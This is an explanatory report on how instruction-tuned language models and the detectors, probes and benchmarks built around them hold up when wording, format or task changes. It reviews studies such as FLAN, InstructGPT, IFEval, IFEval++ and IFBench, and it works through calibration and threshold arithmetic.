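# Reliability of instruction-tuned language models when instructions and tasks change

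## Instruction-tuned models, the shifts they meet, and how detectors are scored

An instruction-tuned language model, such as a chat assistant, is one that its developers have trained further on instructions and responses so that it carries out requests stated in ordinary language. Organisations that deploy such a model usually add measurements to it, such as a benchmark score for how well it follows instructions, or an automatic check that flags answers likely to be wrong or requests likely to be abusive. Each of these was fitted or tested on a particular sample of inputs, and users then send other inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and they call an input from a different source or process out-of-distribution. The mismatch can make a check's numbers wrong while they still look plausible.

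### Why unfamiliar requests are the normal case

The older way to build a language system was to collect many labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and train on them. The resulting system handles new film reviews but little else. In *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) contrast this with learning from instructions, which aims to produce a system that can handle unfamiliar input, including tasks for which nobody collected examples.

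In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described one version of this training method, which they called instruction tuning. They started with a language model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten handwritten templates for each. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test the model on one cluster, they trained it on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt and FLAN used the template that did best on development data.

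*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 using requests its customers had typed. Contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers trained a second network on the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The customers' requests looked little like the public datasets, with open-ended generation making up 45.6% of them and classification 3.5%. Graded on such requests, the finished model, InstructGPT, won 73% of comparisons against a baseline, while models tuned on two public collections of tasks won 27% and 30%. InstructGPT had the advantage of training on prompts from the same service. The test prompts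 came from customers absent from the training data, but those customers all used one company's product in one period.

InstructGPT also summarised code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its tuning data. The ability to follow instructions therefore generalises beyond the training sample, but unevenly, and developers cannot list in advance the requests on which a model will fail.

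### Instruction shift and task shift

An instruction shift is a change in how a request is worded, formatted or constrained while the underlying task stays the same. For example, in natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. FLAN's developers trained it on ten phrasings of this question for each dataset, so a user who phrases it in an eleventh way creates an instruction shift. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that valid instructions absent from training lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points on average.

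A task shift is a change in the kind of problem a model is given. One example is training FLAN on translation, sentiment and commonsense questions, then asking it to do natural language inference for the first time.

The line between a change of instruction and a change of task is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some of FLAN's templates reversed the task, turning a sentiment dataset into requests to write a film review. When Wei and colleagues tested on natural language inference, they also dropped the paraphrase datasets from training because they judged the two tasks too similar for a fair test. Researchers therefore have to judge how different a task must be to count as new. In real use, instructions and tasks change together, along with topics and users, and a detector that does badly on a new dataset may be failing because of any of these changes.

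### Detectors, and how to train a linear probe

A detector is any procedure that scores an input or an output for some property. Unfamiliarity scores, or out-of-distribution detectors, measure how far an input is from a model's training data. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Confidence scores estimate the chance that an answer is right, often from the probability that the model assigns to its own words. Reward models, such as the one used to train InstructGPT, which predicts human preferences, rate whole responses, so they can be used to evaluate responses as well as to train models.

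The linear probe is the simplest of these to describe exactly. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to such states, at first in image-recognition networks, while leaving the network itself untouched. With two classes the probe computes

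$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the labelled examples most probable. Because this is a convex problem, the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, built a typical modern probe to detect factual errors in medicine. They paired each of 500 examination questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one. They then asked a model whether each answer was medically correct and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every second layer. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to 400 of the questions and tested it on the other 100, keeping the right and wrong versions of each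 question on the same side of the split. As a sanity check, they retrained the probe on shuffled labels. It then performed at chance, which suggests that the original probe had picked up correctness and was not merely exploiting the many dimensions of the hidden state.

The vector $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it. The probe can go wrong when a new prompt format shifts every hidden state by the same vector $v$. Then $w \cdot h + b$ changes by $w \cdot v$ for every input, correct or incorrect. The probe still ranks inputs in the same order, but its scores are all too high or all too low. Real formats will not shift hidden states this uniformly.

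### IFEval: instructions that a program can check

To study whether a model follows instructions, or whether a detector can tell when it has not, researchers need labels that do not depend on taste, which rules out instructions like "Write with a funny tone." In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark IFEval from requirements that a short program can check. Its 25 instruction types include using given keywords, writing a minimum number of words, avoiding commas, putting the whole output in JSON (a data format) and ending with an exact phrase.

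The benchmark's 541 prompts, including their varied phrasings, all come from a single process. Zhou and colleagues began with base prompts and added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and then to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a good score would not simply reflect familiarity with one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

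IFEval has a strict score and a loose one because a plain text match can fail a response over its formatting. For example, if the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks cause the match to fail. The loose score accepts a response if it passes after any combination of three edits: removing the formatting marks, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. This accepts the bolded sentence, but it can also pass a response that broke its word limit if the dropped line held the surplus words. IFEval reports both scores per instruction and per prompt, and a prompt counts only if the response satisfies every instruction in it. In late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of prompts on the strict score.

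By 2024 that headroom had nearly gone in some categories, such as the language of the response, where the model comparison *Eureka* (2024) showed scores approaching 100%. Researchers still use IFEval, often beside harder successors. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, pairs it with IFBench, which has 58 types. Saturated categories are a particular problem for work on detectors, because they provide almost no failures on which to fit or test a detector.

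### Error rates, ranking and calibration

Call the inputs that a detector is meant to catch positives and the rest negatives. A threshold $\tau$ turns scores into decisions: the detector flags whatever scores above it. Two kinds of error follow,

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{negatives flagged}}{\text{all negatives}}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{positives not flagged}}{\text{all positives}}.$$

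Lowering the threshold $\tau$ reduces misses but increases false positives. Developers commonly choose $\tau$ by fixing an acceptable false positive rate. For a 5% rate, they score a calibration set of negatives and set $\tau$ so that 5% of those scores lie above it. This procedure does not take into account the inputs the detector will receive later.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out altogether. It is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative,

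$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}),$$

with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.0. Since only the order of the scores matters, one can add a constant to all of them, double them, or put them through any other increasing function, and AUROC will not move. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have different units, and it also makes it blind to a whole class of failures.

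Calibration concerns a different property, whether a score can stand as a probability. Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe is to sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

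$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 75%, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence, while accuracy in the second bin matches it. The first bin holds 60% of the questions, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

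A low ECE does not mean that the confidence is useful for picking out errors. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. ECE also depends on choices that papers do not always specify. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition left the binning ambiguous. Small samples also inflate ECE. Mishra and colleagues found a mean ECE of 0.34 for raw probe scores and 0.135 after Platt scaling, a standard correction that refits the scores with a simple curve. They compare these with a conventional standard of 0.05. But they had only about 100 test items for each figure, and if those were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated score an ECE near 0.1. The raw scores are certainly badly calibrated, but it is hard to tell how far off the corrected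 ones are.

Repairs of this kind depend on the training, validation and test data all coming from the same distribution, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. It no longer holds when the format or the task changes.

### When the ranking transfers and the threshold does not

A detector can transfer across a shift in two ways. In ranking transfer, it still orders the new inputs correctly. In threshold transfer, its old cut-off still gives the old error rates. An artificial example shows how they differ.

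Let negatives have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let positives follow N(2,1). A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of negatives and misses 36% of positives. For AUROC, take the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's. It is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it exceeds zero with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. (The general formula, for means $d'$ standard deviations apart, is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives.)

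Now suppose users adopt a new prompt format that adds 1 to every score, so negatives follow N(1,1) and positives follow N(3,1). The means are still 2 apart, so AUROC is still 0.92, and a researcher who checked only AUROC on the new format would see no problem. But the old threshold now flags 26% of negatives.

What this means in practice depends on how rare the positives are. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive, is

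$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-\text{miss rate})}{\pi(1-\text{miss rate}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{false positive rate}},$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of positives in the traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a true positive, so that 100,000 requests contain 100 of them.

| | Old format, threshold 1.645 | New format, threshold 1.645 | New format, threshold 2.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
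| False positive rate | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 36% | 9% | 36% |
| Requests flagged per 100,000 | about 5,060 | about 26,000 | about 5,060 |
| True positives among them | 64 | 91 | 64 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 0.35% | 1.3% |

Before the shift, a reviewer reads about 79 flagged requests to find one real case, even though the detector has an AUROC of 0.92. After the shift, the reviewer has to read about 285. The detector also catches more positives than before, so a team that tracked only those catches would conclude that performance had improved.

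A format that subtracts 1 from the detector's scores is arguably worse. False positives drop to 0.4%, but the detector misses 74% of positives. This failure can go unnoticed because the review queue empties and nobody complains.

In this example, raising the threshold to 2.645 restores the original error rates, and finding that threshold requires only a sample of negatives in the new format. But live traffic is unlabelled, and estimating error rates without labels is hard. The fix also depends on the shift affecting both classes equally. If the new format raised only the negatives' scores, AUROC would drop to 0.76 and no threshold would restore the old error rates. Even with an equal shift, a test set with half its inputs in each format would have an AUROC of 0.90, which would not look alarming, although its false positive rate at the old threshold would have tripled to about 15%.

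Real detectors behave something like this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for misuse detectors to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between about 12% and 27%, depending on which of four chat models it was applied to. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could easily have been a percentage point or two away from 5%, but sampling noise doesn't explain a rate of 27%. Other shifts have smaller effects, and some lower the rate. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold meant to make a probe fire on 10% of general text made it fire on 3.8% of number-heavy answers and 12.7% of chat instructions. These are firing rates, not error rates, because the text wasn't labelled for what the model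 had memorised.

The medical probe shows both kinds of transfer. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite each textbook question as a patient's question, a clinical note and colloquial chat, then applied the textbook probe to every version. On Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, AUROC fell from 0.81 on textbook prose to 0.68–0.73 on the other styles. The cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial chat. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the ranking carries over between styles but the score scale does not.

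The second half of that claim is well supported, though the swing from 1.00 to 0.04 probably overstates the effect. Each cut-off was chosen on the same 200 test items used to judge it, and the best layer was picked separately for each style, so some of the swing may come from comparing different probes. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 was 2.5 to 5.5 points less accurate than the best one. The ranking partly survives, losing around 0.1 in AUROC, but a deployer who had been promised 0.81 might reasonably find that loss too large.

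A working detector's fitted parts are its weights, the layer they are applied to, the threshold, and perhaps a curve that turns scores into probabilities. Each can be fitted on a different sample, and each can fail separately. Interpreting an experiment that applies a detector or a robustness score to new inputs therefore requires knowing what the researchers fitted and on which inputs, exactly what they changed, and whether the ranking, the threshold or the calibration still worked.

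## The same request in different words

A person who wants a model to answer a multiple-choice question can phrase the request in dozens of ways. Instruction tuning is meant to make the wording unimportant by teaching the model to act on what a request means. Researchers began testing this on a large scale in 2023, and they have since disagreed about how much of the sensitivity to wording they found comes from the models and how much comes from the grading.

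### Wordings that training did not include

For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing. Twelve students wrote an instruction for each task in their own words, producing 319 instructions. The tasks came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Lite, a smaller mixed collection. The researchers tested five models from the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families with instructions from the models' training collections, and then with the students' instructions.

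All five models lost accuracy on the students' wordings, though probably less than is stated in the paper's text. The average loss given there is more than five percentage points, and the largest Flan-T5 loses 6.9. In the results table, overall losses range from 2.2 to 5.6 points and average 3.8, and the same Flan-T5 loses 2.2. The table's figures are safer to quote because they are broken down by task.

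On MMLU, the effect of rewording ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.2, while the smaller Alpaca's accuracy at sorting texts into several categories roughly halved, from 32.1% to 16.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that MMLU was less affected because the students' instructions for it happened to resemble the training ones. In Flan-T5's internal representations, the MMLU instructions were closer to their nearest training instruction than the BIG-Bench instructions were to theirs, but across individual instructions, distance was only weakly related to lost accuracy (p = 0.08).

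The spread in accuracy between wordings matters at least as much as the average. When the largest Flan-T5 answered BIG-Bench questions, its mean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points on unfamiliar wordings, but the standard deviation across wordings rose from 1.8 points to 8.5. A developer who ships a single prompt may therefore get accuracy far from the average. Larger models were no more consistent across wordings, at least between 80 million and 11 billion parameters. In a test on seven datasets, Flan-T5 did better with an instruction it had seen in training for an entirely different task than with a correct instruction it had not seen.

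To reduce the loss, the researchers trained the model to give similar outputs for equivalent instructions. They froze its weights and put a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 training examples. Training then adjusted the soft prompt to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8.$$

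The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the model's predictions for each next token after the original instruction with those after the paraphrase, so it penalizes the soft prompt whenever the rewording changes the output.

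Accuracy on unseen wordings rose by 0.4 to 3.7 points. The gain is modest, but unfamiliar wording had lowered accuracy by only a few points. On BIG-Bench, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar wordings shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. The paraphrases alone achieved little, and Flan-T5 lost more than nine points on the unseen BIG-Bench wordings when the researchers retrained all its weights on the paraphrases without the penalty.

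### Formatting alone

Students' instructions differ in content and tone as well as in wording, so some might be worse than others. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, removed that possibility by keeping the words the same and changing only the layout. They wrote a small grammar of prompt layouts that varies the separator after a label such as "Passage", the label's capitalisation, the spacing between fields, and whether letters or Roman numerals mark the options. They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification tasks, kept the worked examples in the prompt fixed, and recorded the spread, the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

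The median spread across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. If one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least two points under one layout, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least two points under another.

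The gap between the best and worst layouts overstates the difference a typical user would notice. If accuracies across layouts are roughly normally distributed, the range across ten layouts averages about 3.1 standard deviations, while two random layouts differ by about 1.1 on average. A median spread of 7.5 points then corresponds to a difference of under three points between two random layouts. A 76-point spread, however, means that some layout made the model fail the task altogether or made the scoring fail.

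### Larger models and easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024; not the Zhou who led IFEval) compared earlier and later members of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions ordered by how difficult people find them. Scaling and tuning made answers more stable across natural phrasings, but pockets of variability remained across levels of difficulty. The later models also had no range of easy questions on which users could count on them not to err. Early models had often avoided answering, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, so users could less easily tell from the reply that they had worded a question poorly.

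### Cousin prompts and reliable@k

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on IFEval, the benchmark of requirements that a program can check. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still score that well when the prompts change slightly. In a pilot, they phrased the word limits in 48 IFEval prompts as "at least", "at most" and "around", and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, fail many prompts it had passed.

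Their main benchmark, IFEval++, gives each of the 541 original prompts nine "cousins", three each of three kinds. For example, one IFEval prompt requests a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A rephrased cousin makes the same request in other words. A distractor cousin adds a requirement that the grading program ignores, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. A reconfigured cousin changes the original requirement, here to "around 450 words". Where a requirement has no adjustable value, as with JSON output, the reconfigured cousin changes the task instead.

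A language model wrote the cousins, and some of them were impossible or ungradable. A second model, GPT-5-mini, read each candidate along with the grading program's source code and flagged anything suspect. Dong and colleagues discarded the flagged candidates and generated more until every prompt had nine cousins. They tested this filter by planting errors in 3,000 prompts, and it caught 2,997.

The score for a group of $k$ prompts is all or nothing. If $y_j$ is the response to the $j$-th prompt,

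$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{passed}(y_j) = k\right),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark reports the average over all groups. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary IFEval accuracy. With $k = 10$ the model must satisfy the original and all nine cousins.

Reliable@10 can drop sharply even when average accuracy does not change. A model that passes each of a task's ten variants independently with probability 0.9 passes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A model with the same average accuracy that fails every variant of one task in ten and passes every variant of the rest scores 90%. Reliable@10 therefore depends on both how often a model fails and how widely its failures are spread across tasks.

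Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested. It scored 58.0% on IFEval and 22.2% on reliable@10, a drop of 35.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B lost more points, 38.2, but started from a higher score, so its relative drop was smaller. GPT-5 did best, with a relative drop of 18.3%, or 17.5 points.

The table below compares these results with two reference values. The first is the score a model would get if it passed each variant independently, with a probability equal to its IFEval accuracy. The second comes from a control in which Dong and colleagues gave four models each original prompt ten times with random sampling and counted how often all ten responses passed.

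| Model | IFEval accuracy | All ten, if failures were independent | All ten repeats of one prompt | All ten cousins (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | not reported | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | not reported | 22.2% |

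Every model does better than it would if its failures were independent, so failures cluster on prompts that are hard in any wording. A good part of the drop also appears when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B lost 20 points this way, a little over half of its 38-point fall. The comparison is rough because the cousin runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and the repeats did not. Still, an application that samples its responses will have some of this unreliability however its users word their requests.

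The models' ranking changes too. Gemma-3-27B was 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval accuracy but seventh on reliable@10, so a buyer using the usual benchmark would have passed over one of the steadier models. Newer models were generally steadier, in line with the *Nature* study. Llama-3.3-70B reached 71.0%, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor of the same size. These figures do not cover models released after September 2025.

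### The case that the grader is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. Many benchmarks ignore the model's written reply and compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, such as "A" or "B", as the next piece of text. Others search the reply for an answer in a fixed format. A new wording can change how a model expresses its answer without changing the answer, and both methods then record an error.

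One of their prompt templates shows how this can happen. In it, the model is instructed to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction should put nearly all its probability for the first word on "I". A scorer that compares only the letters A to D at that position is comparing the small probabilities left over, and the most probable letter may have little to do with the option the model would have written a few words later.

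Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers in the conventional way and also with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates and is probably a slip for 1.7. The correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates, which is 1 when the orders are identical, rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

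They also tested MATH, a set of competition problems for which the conventional scorer already used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Ranking agreement there was about 0.96 with both methods. A good conventional grader therefore also removes the problem, so lenient grading by the judge is unlikely to be the explanation. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the period of the early studies, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

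This matters for the 2023 experiments because Sun and colleagues scored answers by option probabilities, as did Sclar and colleagues for their main results. Sclar and colleagues also tried matching the start of the reply against the expected answer and found even larger spreads, as the artefact account would predict. The 76-point spread and the halving of Alpaca's accuracy are the sort of result that a mismatch between template and scorer produces, and so is the finding that familiar wrong instructions beat unfamiliar right ones. A familiar instruction may help mostly by prompting the model to answer with a bare label, which is the form of answer the scorer measures.

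But this evidence supports stable averages more strongly than stable answers to individual questions. Hua and colleagues had three students grade 600 replies per dataset, covering 50 questions under all twelve templates. Across the six datasets, 73% of questions got the same verdict every time. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the share was 86%, so the model was right under some templates and wrong under others on seven of the 50 questions. Its accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, only 52% of questions kept the same verdict. Some of this variation is noise in the grading, particularly for questions about stories, where the students agreed less. On the two science sets, they agreed almost perfectly.

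Rankings were also less stable on harder material. For the same four open models, using the judge raised the correlation on GPQA Diamond from 0.15 to only 0.50. The higher figure of 0.90 that Hua and colleagues report includes three proprietary models, which were probably far enough ahead to keep the overall order steady. The artefact is large and probably accounts for the most dramatic numbers in the older work. Once it is removed, a model's benchmark score hardly depends on wording, but its answer to a particular user sometimes does.

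### Whether the objection reaches IFEval++

Hua and colleagues did not test any benchmark of format requirements, and their main criticism mostly does not apply to such benchmarks. If a user asks for a reply without commas, a reply with commas is wrong however good its content. Hua and colleagues instructed their judge to consider only the final answer, so it would pass a correct reply that left out "I have chosen option", the wording specified in the template. This is sensible for measuring knowledge of science, but it would hide formatting failures that matter when another program has to read the output.

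Program-checked benchmarks can still contain grading errors. Dong and colleagues used IFEval's strict score, which fails a correct closing sentence if the model puts it in bold. They also repaired 49 of the 541 original prompts. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program checked for fewer than six. Another required an exact repetition of a text containing commas but also banned commas.

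An all-or-nothing score magnifies the effect of any such errors that remain. If 1% of the generated cousins were defective, about 9% of groups would contain at least one, and no model could pass those groups except by luck. The filter was nearly perfect on planted errors, but natural errors may be subtler, so it is unclear how many remain. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of groups, so at most 21.6% can be impossible. Dong and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that most cases are valid, but defects could still explain a noticeable part of GPT-5's drop.

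The result for the instruction to write entirely in capitals looks especially doubtful. The average score across six strong models fell from 79.7% to 38.7%, the largest fall for any instruction type, while the score for giving the response a title fell by only 3.1 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty identifying which tokens contain lowercase letters. But even GPT-5 scored only 80.4% before the all-or-nothing rule applied, which is surprisingly low for writing in capitals. The grading program also requires the text to be in English, so a language detector that sometimes misidentifies capitalised text would produce the same pattern.

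The cousins differ from their originals in more than wording. "Around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400 words", and "around" was the hardest kind of limit for Qwen3-8B in the pilot. A distractor adds work even if it isn't graded. The model that wrote new tasks was instructed that they should typically be more challenging than the originals. Much of the fall to reliable@10 therefore comes from somewhat different and often harder requests. In this report's terms, only the rephrased cousins are purely an instruction shift.

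The losses are smaller for rephrasings alone. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, 5.5 points below its IFEval accuracy, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 88.9% of the time, a loss of 3.2 points. Weaker models lost more: GPT-3.5 fell by 13.2 points and Qwen3-0.6B by 16.6. When distractors replaced the rephrasings, Llama-3.3-70B dropped to 80.0%. A strong model from 2025 thus handled plain rewording fairly well but had more trouble when the request itself changed slightly, as real users' requests often do.

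### What a deployer can do about it

Published material seldom helps a deployer predict how rewording a prompt will affect a particular model. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, noted that model cards and launch posts often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can write variants of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best, so a deployer cannot rely on the model to choose the phrasing. The developer's hidden system prompt can also affect reliability. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a system prompt describing the user's persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and one that called the model highly skilled at following instructions brought no improvement.

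Training on reworded requests helps. Dong and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 additional cousin prompts, paired with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the check. Reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45%, while tuning on a general instruction dataset lowered it slightly. However, the new cousins came from the same 541 original prompts as the test set, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The gain is good evidence that training on some cousins of a request improves performance on its other cousins, but it provides little evidence about requests from other sources.

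The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and keep one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. This works because IFEval comes with a program that checks whether a response meets its requirements. For most requests, a deployer has no such program and would have to rely on a detector to choose among the responses, and that detector might also be sensitive to wording.

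## Constraints and tasks that training did not cover

Users set requirements that a model's training did not cover, and a high score on IFEval's 25 instruction types may be a poor guide to how well the model meets them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new types of checkable constraint.

### IFBench and the gap it found

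Some of the constraints came from users, who told the researchers what they had tried with chatbots. The researchers wrote the rest to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short program can check, such as one that requires two declarative sentences for every question. They attached the constraints to real user requests that had been left out of the public release of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators checked every pairing, because some constraints don't fit some requests. For example, a constraint about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The benchmark has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

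By then, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints better than the general skill of following instructions. Developers could train on those constraints directly. For example, the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

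The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a writer who has practised neither. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar constraints of equal difficulty, which IFBench does not do.

By late 2026 the best IFBench scores were much higher. Price Per Token, a site that republishes data from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ranked MiniMax M3 first among 242 models at 82.9%, followed by Nemotron 3 Ultra at 81.4% and Qwen3.7 Max at 80.5%. The best models had already scored above 95% on IFEval by 2025, about 13 points higher than MiniMax M3's IFBench score. The average across all 242 models was 50.0%, roughly the level most leading models failed to reach when IFBench came out. Model size does not fully explain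 the scores, since LLM Stats' *IFBench* page lists the same score, 76.5%, for Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion and 397 billion parameters.

The newer scores are weaker evidence than the 2025 scores of how models handle unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues published their constraints and checking programs. Ai2, the institute where most of them work, reports that Artificial Analysis then added IFBench to the index it uses to compare models. Developers therefore have the means and a reason to train on these constraints or similar ones. Some of the improvement is probably real generalisation, but the scores cannot show how much.

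### Training on other constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether training on one set of constraints improves performance on another. They wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and added IFEval's 25. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a program checked which constraints each response met, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

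For TÜLU-3-8B, an open model from Ai2, the paper's introduction reports a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The 45.9 is probably a mistake, because the results tables list 44.6 for this model and 45.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two starting scores are those of the finished TÜLU-3, but the new training began from an earlier version that scored 81.1 and 25.5. The table below uses the scores of the models that the researchers actually trained.

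| Model family | Tuned model before (IFEval / IFBench) | Tuned model after | Untuned base model after, trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned version: TÜLU-3-8B) | 81.1 / 25.5 | 92.2 / 44.6 | 88.2 / 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 / 31.3 | 89.1 / 45.9 | 87.8 / 53.7 |
| OLMo2 | 61.7 / 16.7 | 74.5 / 44.6 | 70.4 / 46.6 |

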